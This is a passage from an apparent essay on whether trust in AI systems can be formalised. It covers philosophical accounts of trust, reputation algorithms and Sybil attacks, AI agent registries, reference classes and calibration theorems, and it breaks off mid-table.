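The best reply is that people do trust each other even when they are coldly calculating. Simpson describes a group of oligarchs who agree to raise their prices one after another, so that nobody suspects a cartel. The oligarch who goes first has to trust the others not to keep their prices low and take the customers. The oligarchs feel no affection for each other, and the first one acts only because there are good reasons to expect the others to follow. Williamson would have to deny that this is trust, and that much else people ordinarily call trust is trust.

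Even if Williamson is right, his argument does not undermine formalisation, because he thought calculation was the right way to understand business and objected only to calling it trust. His view suits machines particularly well. A hospital may offend a radiologist by having a colleague check all of their work, but it can check an X-ray program as often as it likes without that risk.

### Trust as not asking questions

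Nguyen thinks that people can trust objects. On his account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will, rather than a belief or a view of anyone's motives. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do the job with a disposition to deflect questions about accepting it. An experienced climber who trusts a rope gives it no thought, and so can concentrate on the climb.

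Nguyen's best evidence comes from cases where trust changes but the estimate of reliability apparently doesn't. After another driver lost control on a narrow country highway and hit his car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and would have assessed their good will the same way, but he couldn't stop worrying about them. New climbers often haven't yet gained this kind of trust. They know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but they can't stop thinking about the rope. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored.

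A defender of the estimate view could say that Nguyen's gut feeling about the odds had changed, even if his considered opinion hadn't. That is possible, but it would mean a person has two estimates, and that asking for their opinion reveals only one.

The account also explains betrayal differently. Nguyen would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but he reacts more sharply when his car's steering fails or his phone starts to scroll by itself. He thinks this is because people build such things into their own actions, much as they do their hands and their memory. People also speak of being betrayed by a failing memory. If he is right, Baier was wrong to assume that betrayal always requires another person with motives or commitments.

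Calibration requires somebody to compare a system's answers with what actually happened, but a person who trusts in Nguyen's sense has stopped doing so. A doctor with this attitude could easily miss an update that made the X-ray program worse. Nguyen makes a similar point about Google Search, which can change without its users knowing.

However, Nguyen's account allows some checking. People can test a rope before they come to trust it, and they can keep asking general questions afterwards. He imagines a researcher who studies the failures of human memory but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. She still trusts her memory. In the same way, a doctor could accept every report from the X-ray program while the hospital audits a sample each month.

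An estimate of reliability can also show when it is worth trusting a program without question, though the estimate is not itself the trust. Suppose a doctor can check a report in two minutes and always finds any mistake, while a missed mistake wastes an hour on average. Checking then saves time only if the program is wrong in more than 1 report in 30. If it is wrong on 1 adult wrist in 100, accepting a report without question loses 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes needed to check. If it is wrong on 1 child's wrist in 10, accepting a report loses six minutes on average, so the doctor should check.

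### Not questioning and not monitoring

Other philosophers define trust by what people do rather than by what they think. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed in 2020 that someone trusts a system when they are willing to rely on it and plan to do so without seeking or processing further information about what it can do. This resembles Burgess's idea that a receiver who trusts completely doesn't check.

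A person can meet one definition of trust without meeting the other. A doctor with forty people waiting may plan to use the program without checking it, yet worry about every report. This doctor trusts the program if trust means not monitoring it, but not if trust means not questioning it. Viehoff cites cases Gordon describes in which people seem to trust someone while still monitoring them, which is a problem for both definitions.

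Not monitoring is much easier to formalise than an unquestioning attitude, because an observer can count how often someone checks. But the attitude could be measured too. Two doctors who never check may differ in how much it would take to make them start. An experimenter could adapt the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, making the program gradually worse and recording when each doctor began to question it. Nguyen's argument is a serious one against identifying trust with an estimate of reliability, but it replaces the estimate with an attitude that researchers could also measure.

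### Several attitudes with one name

Simpson thinks philosophers can't agree on a definition of trust because the word doesn't name a single thing. It can refer to a feeling, as when a husband resolves to trust his wife and not be jealous. It can refer to an expectation of someone, as when a person lends a car and trusts the borrower to return it on time. It can also refer to a belief, as when someone trusts a colleague because they know the colleague is honourable, or to an action, as when a patrol follows its scout, trusting him to spot an ambush.

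The verb "trust" also takes several grammatical forms. People trust a bus driver *to* stop in the centre of town, a friend *with* a pet tortoise, or Jenny *as* an electrician, and sometimes they simply trust someone. Unlike "I rely on her", "I trust her" is complete without saying what for.

Simpson reports finding counterexamples to every definition of trust he examined. A two-year-old looking forward to breakfast trusts her father, for instance, although she may have no idea what a commitment is. But the many uses of "trust" are related, unlike the two meanings of "bank" (a financial institution and the side of a river). Simpson suggests that the uses grew out of one root notion, reliance on other people's free cooperation, as speakers applied it to new situations.

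If Simpson is right, no formula can cover everything that people call trust, so Gambetta's probability fails as a definition of trust in general. A formula could still describe one kind of trust, provided its author says which kind. Simpson counts the belief that someone is trustworthy as one genuine kind among several, which is more than Baier or Williamson would allow, so his argument limits the estimate view to that kind without refuting it there.

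His argument also helps explain why researchers disagree about what trust questionnaires measure, since one doctor may answer with a prediction and another with a feeling. A vague question can still be useful. For decades, surveys around the world have asked whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with people. The question doesn't specify which people, or what they would be trusted to do. Simpson cites studies in which people who gave the trusting answer reported better health and lived longer. But a score that predicts health doesn't necessarily show whether anyone's trust is too high or too low.

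### Keeping the word for machines

Zanotti and colleagues accept that trust between people involves more than reliability, but want to keep the term "trustworthy AI". They begin by asking what the term is useful for. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and accuracy comes under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. The others include privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight, which a demand for reliable AI alone would not obviously cover.

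They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. In both, the truster is vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome, and the trustee must be reliable, but trust also requires some further assurance. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder, that assurance comes from the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, it comes from the values that people have built into its design and use.

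Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these programs performed about as well as doctors in tests, but some did significantly worse on dark skin. This is partly a matter of reliability, since separate error rates for different skin tones would reveal it. Zanotti and colleagues also ask who is responsible when a program that nobody can interpret makes a wrong diagnosis, and error rates are less help in answering that. Their proposal reasonably defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" in regulation, but it doesn't refute Ryan, who could accept all seven requirements and give them a different name.

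Viehoff treats the dispute as a problem in conceptual engineering, which asks what concepts it would be best for people to have. Trust could be limited to agents such as people or extended to objects, and he finds that either concept would work well enough if everyone knowingly used the same one. In practice people don't, and he thinks critics such as Ryan have overlooked that if trust doesn't apply to machines, distrust doesn't either. People who objected to a product could then say only that they would rather not rely on it. Viehoff thinks they need a stronger word, especially for technology that is hard to understand, comes from large companies and is difficult to avoid.

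He admits that whether this benefit outweighs the danger of making people gullible is partly an empirical question. The benefit may also be smaller than he suggests, because people can distrust the company instead, as the voice assistant users Keyes interviewed did. In any case, the argument concerns how people should talk. A doctor can expect a program to be right only 60% of the time whether or not anyone calls this distrust.

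Dorsch and Deroy take nearly the opposite view, that it is enough to communicate how reliable a system is. A doctor would then need an accuracy figure for wrists like the one on the screen, but would not need assurance that the program has the patient's interests at heart. On this view, Baier's distinction holds but doesn't matter, at least for deciding whether to act on a report. This approach works only if somebody has measured the right figure and the doctor knows how to use it.

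### Reliance first, trust second

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a quantity that reliance already has, as a journey has a speed, whereas most philosophers look for something to add to reliance to make it trust. He thinks people should want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient, and a result of what the system can actually do. Trust measures the efficiency. It is high when people spend little effort monitoring the system or are very confident that it is reliable.

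Suppose two doctors appropriately accept and reject the X-ray program's advice on exactly the same wrists. One checks every report and the other checks one in ten. If they are otherwise alike, their reliance is equally appropriate, but the second doctor trusts the program more because the same results took less effort.

On this account, anyone who relies on something trusts it to some degree. Kant's neighbours therefore trusted him, and a terrified novice halfway up a cliff trusts the rope, at least slightly. Baier and Nguyen would reject this, and Ferrario doesn't expect everyone to agree. He points out that such an account is testable, because researchers can measure appropriate and efficient reliance directly. But trust can be high either because a doctor is confident in the program or because the doctor has found an easy way to monitor it, and researchers can't tell which from the level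 of trust alone. They would do better to report confidence and checking separately.

For the reasons Baier gave, an estimate of reliability is an unconvincing account of what people mean by "trust". It is still a good thing to measure in people who use machines, because the philosophers' objections don't rule out measuring it. A hospital would also have to decide who must answer to the patient when the program misses a fracture, since that can't be determined from the program's error rate or how often the doctor checks its results.

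## The case that no algorithm can measure trust or truth for everyone

A person can accept that reliability estimates are useful and still deny that any of them holds for everyone. Some of the best support for this view comes from people who formalise trust themselves. Bergstra and Burgess, for example, call the decision to trust a matter of policy and add that "no one can tell us what is the right thing to do".

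### One record, two rankings

One of the choices that Bergstra and Burgess leave to the truster is the starting value. They suggest 1, ½ or 0 for an agent nobody has tried, depending on whether the truster is trusting, neutral or untrusting by nature. Suppose a new X-ray program was right on 9 of its first 10 wrists, and an older one was right on 85 of 100. If the starting value counts for as much as two wrists, the estimates are:

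| Starting value | New program | Older program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.853 |
| ½ | 0.833 | 0.843 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.833 |

A trusting doctor would pick the new program, and the other two doctors would pick the older one. All three have seen the same results and done the arithmetic correctly.

This disagreement fades as results come in. After 1,000 wrists, the choice of starting value can change an estimate by only about 0.002. But doctors can also disagree about how far back to look, and more results don't settle that. Suppose one program was right on 92 of its last 100 wrists but only 16 of its last 20, and another was right on 88 of its last 100 and 18 of its last 20. A doctor who suspects that an update damaged the first program will look at the last 20 and rate the second program higher, while a doctor who thinks the first merely had a run of blurred images will look at all 100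 and rate the first higher.

A hospital can check which memory length would have predicted past results best, but only after somebody has decided what counts as accuracy. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on ratings of sellers of online services to AI agents, using only the record of who has paid whom. It tested whether a rating picked out the new seller that each buyer went on to pay. The longest memory tested, 90 days, did best at ranking that seller above a randomly chosen rival. But 30 days did best at ranking that seller first, which it did for 24.7% of buyers, against 22.8% for 90 days.

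Bergstra and Burgess conclude that trust is "fundamentally *ad hoc*". That is too strong if it means that any choice is as good as another. They consider one policy excessive themselves: damnation, in which a single failure makes an agent completely untrustworthy. A hospital that followed it would have to reject both programs and every radiologist. Once the hospital has specified what it wants from its estimates, it can test policies against past cases and discard the bad ones. Several policies may remain, and they can still rank two programs differently.

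### Trust passed along a chain

People with no record of their own often ask someone who has one. Bergstra and Burgess point out that trust doesn't pass reliably from one person to the next. If a doctor trusts a colleague and the colleague trusts an X-ray program, it doesn't follow that the doctor should trust the program. The colleague may be good at reading X-rays but bad at judging software. The program's maker may also have promised a version tuned to the scanners at the colleague's hospital, but made no promise to the doctor's hospital. If the doctor trusts the colleague to report honestly, the doctor can conclude at most that the program does what it should *for the colleague*.

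People who start with different expectations of a program would reach different estimates from the same recommendation. Suppose the doctor gives the colleague's report a 90% chance of being sound, and the colleague gives the program a 90% chance of being right. If the report is unsound, the doctor is left with their original estimate, so a doctor who started at 50% should say 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%. Multiplying the two 90% figures gives 81%, because it assumes that the program always fails when the report is unsound. Bergstra and Burgess allow multiplication as one possible policy but call it presumptuous to treat it as a law.

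Reputations become less reliable as they pass through more people. Bergstra and Burgess compare reputation to a rumour, which can change each time someone repeats it, so two hospitals can hear different reputations for the same program. Labelling each opinion with its original source would help, but an unreliable messenger can lie about the source. Bergstra and Burgess think it is safer for people to ask first-hand witnesses directly, and they accept that some agents will reasonably ignore reputations altogether.

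### One score for each party

Designers of large networks can't always ensure that everyone has a witness to ask. In file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another, some users passed off fake files or viruses as songs. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving each user one reputation score that everyone could consult.

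EigenTrust begins with each user's own experience. Let $s_{ij}$ be the number of good downloads user $i$ has had from user $j$, minus the number of bad ones. User $i$ then divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

A user's global score $t_j$ is the sum of everyone's trust in that user, where the opinions of high-scoring users count for more:

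$$t_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i$$

A computer can resolve the apparent circularity by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until they stop changing. Suppose A has had equally good experiences with B and C, B trusts only C, and C trusts only A. The scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. B gets half of A's 0.4, C gets the other half plus all of B's 0.2, and A gets all of C's 0.4. The scores form an eigenvector of the table of trust values, which gives the method its name. Bergstra and Burgess suggest a similar calculation for what they call community trust.

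These scores don't estimate reliability. A user who supplied 10 good files and no bad ones has the same $s_{ij}$ as one who supplied 510 good files and 500 bad ones. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a stranger from someone with a bad record, because both get zero. They also acknowledge that two users with equal scores might both be excellent or both be mediocre. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) reports that in simulated markets the scores rise roughly in line with the number of transactions, so they favour experienced users over honest ones.

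Kamvar and colleagues also knew that a group of malicious users could give one another good ratings. To counter this, they named a few users as trusted in advance, such as the network's designers, and gave them a fixed share of everyone's trust at each step. They report that this worked in simulations even when 70% of users conspired. Traupman disputes their evaluation. In his simulations, an attacker who created 50 fake accounts and exchanged good ratings with them more than doubled their score, even with the trusted users.

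### Copying the network

Fake accounts of this kind, called Sybils, also threaten reputation systems other than EigenTrust. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist them if it ever ranks one party above another. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so if two parties swapped all their ratings, their scores would swap too.

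The idea behind the proof is that an attacker can copy the whole network:

1. Take any network in which some party ranks above the attacker. In the example, B has 0.2, and A and C have 0.4 each.
2. B creates three fake parties, A′, B′ and C′, and has them rate one another exactly as A, B and C do.
3. Anyone who swapped each party with its copy would get the same pattern of ratings. A symmetric score must therefore give A′ the same value as A, and C′ the same value as C.
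4. B now controls two identities that tie for first place, and can do business as either of them.

A score that gave everyone the same value would be immune to fake accounts, but useless. Limiting the number of fake accounts doesn't help in general either. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score can protect its ranking from an attacker who can add even one fake account. Traupman counts EigenTrust as symmetric because it gives the same scores no matter who asks. Strictly, though, EigenTrust treats a list of trusted users differently from everyone else, so his simulations are better evidence against it than the theorem is.

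The theorem applies only to scores computed from ratings alone. A medical regulator that checks each doctor's identity can prevent anyone from registering fifty times. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a test record, because fake accounts could change the X-ray program's ratings but not the number of wrists it reads correctly.

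### Scores from one party's viewpoint

The copied network is convincing only to an observer outside both networks. A knows it has dealt with B and C, and it has never heard of A′. *MeritRank* (2022) describes personalised scores, which give a party credit only if a path of ratings leads from the observer to that party. When A is the observer, every copy scores zero unless B vouches for it.

One such score treats ratings as pipes and measures how much water could flow from the observer to each party. If A has rated B at 10 and no other path leads to B, B can pass at most 10 units to anyone it vouches for, even if it rates A′ at a million. According to Loiseau's slides, fake accounts can't raise an attacker's own score under this rule, though an attacker may still climb the ranking by lowering someone else's score. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from the observer, resists both kinds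 of manipulation.

Ramji and colleagues apply the same idea to payments. Suppose a buyer and another customer have both paid a translation service, and the other customer has also paid a new service the buyer has never tried. The new service gets some credit with the buyer, limited by the size of the payments along that route. An attacker can move money between fake accounts for little more than the transaction fee, but to reach the buyer, the fake accounts must pay a service the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score with this buyer can't exceed the amount spent on that service, however many accounts the attacker creates.

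They tested their ratings on 813 buyers. An attacker would have to spend \$8,259, about 20% of everything those buyers had spent, to rank first for all of them. Under a standard method that counts shared customers, the same attack would cost \$358. The safer rating was nearly as accurate, ranking the buyer's next new seller first for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the standard method. These are good results, but accuracy here means predicting what buyers buy, and a buyer can pay for a bad service. The proof also assumes that the attacker runs none of the services the buyer already uses. A buyer who has never paid for anything gets no ratings.

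### Registries for AI agents

AI agents that buy services from one another already have a public reputation system. ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum in January 2026, is a standard for blockchain registries where agents can record their identities and clients can leave feedback. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its first months on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

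The feedback was worse. Clients choose both the number and the label for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate, so an average may combine unrelated quantities. The registry's rules bar owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account to do so, and the median cost of leaving feedback was under six cents on every chain. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback.

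*AgentValve* (2026) also warns that when a buying agent turns a global score directly into a decision to pay, nothing in the score limits how much money the agent puts at risk. Cheng and Friedman's theorem suggests that a better formula for the global score won't fix this while new identities are easy to create. The registries would be more useful as a public store of evidence, with feedback tied to real payments. Each agent could then compute a score from its own viewpoint. Two agents would sometimes disagree about the same seller, and both scores could be justified.

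### Care and the slow testing of truth

Reputation scores are only as reliable as the opinions they are based on. A record of right and wrong answers is more reliable, if somebody can tell which answers are right. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM about the programs behind chatbots, expresses doubt that anyone can identify the right answers quickly.

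The article divides trust between people into judgements of competence, sincerity and care. Engineers could turn competence into a test of whether a machine meets its specifications, and sincerity into a test of whether its builders have kept their word about what it does, been open about how they made it, and satisfied their customers. Care has no test, according to the article, because machines can't care. People should therefore deal with a machine as they would with an unfamiliar merchant, one transaction at a time, and learn the range of conditions in which it works.

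The point about care is less decisive than it seems, because some caring behaviour can be tested. The article describes a caring partner as someone who keeps you informed when an agreement has to change and goes out of their way to meet it. An engineer could test whether a program warns its user when it can't finish a job. But no such test would show a motive, which is the part of trust that Baier thought machines lacked. The test of sincerity has a different weakness, since the registries show how easily a seller can invent satisfied customers.

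The article's account of truth follows the philosopher Bruno Latour, who described how a scientific claim becomes a fact by gaining allies. Scientists test a claim and argue about it until the doubters give up, and they can reopen it if new evidence appears. For example, physicists in the mid-1800s generally believed light moved through an invisible ether. Sensitive instruments failed to detect it, Einstein proposed a theory that did without it, and experiments supported him. The article concludes that science is the most reliable way to find the truth but takes time, and that there may be no way to look up the truth at the moment a chatbot makes a claim.

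This is a fair account of how people come to agree, but it doesn't show that truth differs from one observer to another. If agreement made a claim true, the ether would have existed in 1850, when physicists believed in it, and stopped existing by 1920, when most no longer did. The better explanation is that the physicists of 1850 were wrong.

The article's figures for language models are out of date. It reports early experiments that sometimes cut the rate of made-up answers to about 15%. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 of the final answers right. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. The error rates were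 therefore 2% and about 26%, but neither is strictly a rate of made-up answers, because a model can also get an answer wrong through a mistake in its working.

In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of the model's correct answers as wrong, because the human solutions contained errors that the model then found. An answer key can therefore be wrong, as the article's argument implies, but its errors also imply that the questions had right answers.

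### What Tarski and Rice rule out

Two theorems seem to support the claim that no algorithm can capture truth. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no language rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could use the same kind of self-reference as in Löb's theorem to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. Arithmetic can describe whatever an algorithm can decide, so no algorithm can sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false.

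Tarski's theorem assumes that each sentence of arithmetic is either true or not, so it doesn't make truth relative to an observer. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, and algorithms can check many of its sentences. For example, anyone can confirm that 97 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Reporting the fracture in a certain test image, for example, is a property that only some programs have. If G is one of them, an engineer can combine it with any other program Q by running Q first and giving G the image only if Q finishes. The combined program reports the fracture exactly when Q finishes. An algorithm that could decide this property for every program could therefore decide whether any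 given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

A hospital can nevertheless test its own program on the image and count the test as failed if no answer appears within ten seconds. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, including those that run for ever, but a typical image-reading network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. In principle, engineers could run such a network on every possible image. However, there are 256 to the power of a million possible images with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, so the hospital must rely on a sample. It would have to do so even if Rice's theorem were false.

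### A proof that a machine can check

Mathematics is a harder test for the objection, because programs can now check whole proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any set of true-or-false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination of values for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that the number of steps grows exponentially with $n$ for every method, though perhaps more slowly than $2^n$.

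In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who runs the checker on the same file gets the same answer, whatever they think of OpenAI. They don't have to trust the system that found the proof or know its record. An algorithm can therefore settle the narrow question of whether the conclusion follows from the premises for every observer, so the strongest version of the objection is false.

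People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone had stated the refutation in terms of the puzzle's written length in bits instead of its number of variables. A puzzle with a million variables needs about 20 bits to name each one, so it is at least about 20 million bits long. Trying all the combinations then takes at most 2 to the power of about a twentieth of the length. With a billion variables, which need about 30 bits each, the fraction falls to a thirtieth, and it keeps falling as the puzzles grow. By this measure, trial and error already takes less than exponential time. Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement, but the proof would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

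Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a reader needs only the definitions and the final claim. The reader also has to check that the file makes no extra assumptions, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof depends on. In this case, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which gave people another way to understand the result.

The episode also fits badly with the idea that truth is a matter of gaining allies. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, in many results about which problems are hard. Latour's slow social process explains quite well how they came to rely on it, but they gave it up within days because of a proof.

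A proof checker could confirm that brightening an image slightly never changes the X-ray program's output. But it couldn't prove that the program detects wrist fractures without a formal definition of which patterns of pixels show a fracture, and nobody has one that radiologists would accept in every case.

### Definitions made locally

Perhaps nobody needs a single definition. In *Taking Intelligence Seriously*, Sahil argues that people share fixed structures, such as the calendar, mainly because they had no other way to coordinate on a large scale until now. A parent with a job has to follow the standard week, but a fishing village might prefer to organise its life around tides or whale migration. If AI were cheap and attentive enough, he suggests, each community could keep its own calendar, and software would find the 26 minutes when two people from different communities could meet.

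Sahil writes about formal structures and theories in general and makes no specific proposal about trust. Applied to trust, the idea would be that each hospital defines a serious error in its own way and software translates between the definitions. This would suit a children's clinic that cares about growing bones and a sports clinic that cares about hairline cracks. But software can translate between calendars because they all divide up the same days, whereas two hospitals could compare their error rates only if both had kept the underlying images and later scans. They would also have to trust the translation software, which they could test only on cases where they already agreed about the right answer.

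In both the calendar example and the personalised scores, a single procedure can serve everyone without giving everyone the same answer, so the failure of universal scores does not rule out a universal method. Ramji and colleagues use one formula to produce a different list for each buyer. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* goes further, with a protocol that limits the damage any malicious or incompetent user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups whose tastes are incompatible.

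A local trust value need not be arbitrary. If a doctor reports only a trust of 0.843 in the older X-ray program, another doctor may reject the figure. But if the doctor explains that it comes from 85 right answers in 100, with a starting value of one half that counts for two wrists, anyone can check the calculation and nobody can reasonably dispute it. Others can still dispute whether those 100 wrists and that starting value were the right ones for the decision in hand.

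## Whether a system has one reliability for trust to match

A success rate is always a rate over some set of cases, so the same program can have many. Lee and See's graph has a single axis for what a system can do, as if each system had one place on it. But two doctors who disagree about which 100 wrists to count are disagreeing about what their trust should match.

### One wrist, five success rates

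Suppose an eleven-year-old girl comes to the hospital at night, and a nurse X-rays her wrist with a portable scanner. The program reports no fracture. The hospital has checked 1,000 of its earlier answers against later scans:

| Past cases counted | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrists | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Children's wrists | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Wrists on the portable scanner | 285 of 300 | 95% |
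| Children's wrists on the portable scanner | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Eleven-year-old girls' wrists on the portable scanner at night | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five figures are correct, and the girl belongs to all five groups. A set of past cases used to calculate a frequency is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. The choice affects whether the doctor should rely on the program. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 7, Coleman's threshold is 87.5%, so the doctor should rely on the program according to the first and third rows but not the second and fourth.

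Narrower classes contain cases more like the girl's, but fewer of them. The last row has only one case. The narrowest possible class contains only her wrist tonight, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%, but nobody will know which until a later scan. The fourth row is a compromise, but if the program had made one mistake there instead of three, which could easily happen by luck, the rate would be 95%.

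The overall figure also depends on the mix of patients, so it isn't a property of the program alone. This program was right on 740 of 800 adults, or 92.5%. In a children's clinic where only one patient in ten is an adult, the same program would be right about 81% of the time.

People who don't define probability as a frequency face the same difficulty. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have their own variants of the problem. A doctor who holds that view still has to decide which of the five records should change their opinion, and by how much.

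### The generality problem

Philosophers found a similar problem in the theory of knowledge. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a man called Smith who sees a maple tree near a house and believes it is there. Light from the tree enters his eyes and sets off a chain of events in his nerves and brain. That particular chain happened only once, so any success rate must belong to a type of process, and Smith's process belongs to many types.

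PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who forms a belief by looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be classed as visual perception, as visual perception in favourable conditions, or as visual perception in favourable conditions at that very place and time. If the type is too broad, a glimpse at dusk is rated as reliable as a long look at noon. But a type can also be so narrow that it covers only one belief. The process is then perfectly reliable if the belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false, so every true belief would be justified, even a lucky guess.

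Michael Bishop argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem, and Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied that the problem is specific to reliabilism. On either view, anyone who defines calibrated trust as trust that matches reliability faces the problem.

The problem is less serious for a hospital than for a reliabilist, who needs a principled way to pick the one type of process that determines whether Smith's belief is justified. The hospital can group its patients in several ways and keep the grouping that best predicts the program's mistakes. The gap between 92.5% for adults and 80% for children is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, and children's growing bones explain it. The program therefore has no single reliability, but some reference classes are clearly better than others.

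### Forecasts that an opponent can spoil

Another approach is to have the program give a probability for each case and check whether these forecasts are calibrated. The forecasts then supply the reference classes, because the check groups together all the cases given 70%, for example, and compares that figure with how often the event happened among them. A forecasting method that was guaranteed to pass this check whatever happened would be very convenient.

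No deterministic method can offer that guarantee. Suppose a bank announces each morning the probability that thieves will attack its payment system that day. The thieves read the forecast and attack only if it is below 50%. If the bank forecasts 30% on 60 days and 80% on 40 days, the thieves attack on every 30% day and on none of the 80% days. Knowing the thieves' rule doesn't help the bank, because their response makes any forecast wrong. Even a forecast of 50% fails, because the thieves never attack on those days.

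A calibration score shows how bad this is:

$$C = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{t}\,(\rho_p - p)^2$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of days with forecast $p$, $\rho_p$ is the fraction of those days on which the event happened, and $t$ is the total number of days. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. The bank scores $0.6 \times 0.7^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.55$.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on some pattern of events. Oakes used an opponent who acts partly by chance, so that a forecast of 30% leads to rain with 80% probability. The simpler rule that the thieves follow comes from the statistician Philip Dawid's comment on the paper. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

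Dawid had also proved that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain of being calibrated in the long run. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, finds this troubling because any given forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences of events, in a precise topological sense. "Typical" means typical among all mathematically possible sequences, which may be nothing like those the world produces. Whether a wrist is broken, for instance, doesn't depend on the forecast. But the theorems mean that a forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated.

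### Calibration by tossing a coin

The bank can defend itself by making its forecasts partly random. Suppose it tosses a coin each morning to choose between 49% and 51%, and reveals its forecast only after the thieves have decided what to do. The thieves can't know which forecast the bank chose, so over a long period they attack about equally often on 49% days and 51% days. If they attack on half of all days, each forecast is off by one percentage point and the calibration score is about 0.0001. If they begin to attack on 80% of days, the bank can move to 79% and 81%.

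Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that some randomised method works against every sequence, including those chosen by opponents who keep changing their behaviour. A later survey, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows for the bank:

1. The bank uses only a fixed set of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and plays for a fixed number of days. The number of possible strategies is then finite.
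2. Imagine that the thieves had to reveal their strategy first, including any dice they planned to roll but not the results. The bank could work out the probability of an attack each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over enough days, its calibration score would be small.
3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that a player who may randomise loses nothing by having to commit to a strategy first. The bank therefore has one randomised strategy that keeps its expected score just as small whatever the thieves do.

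The secrecy is essential because, as Belot points out, randomising makes no difference if the opponent sees each day's forecast before acting. A bank that publishes its forecast each morning, for example, would gain nothing by randomising.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

The bank's strategy requires no knowledge of thieves. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use the same method to become calibrated about rain, so calibration can't show that a forecaster understands the subject.

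Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One always forecasts the weather correctly, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Foster and Vohra give a similar example with a third forecaster, who is slightly too cautious:

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
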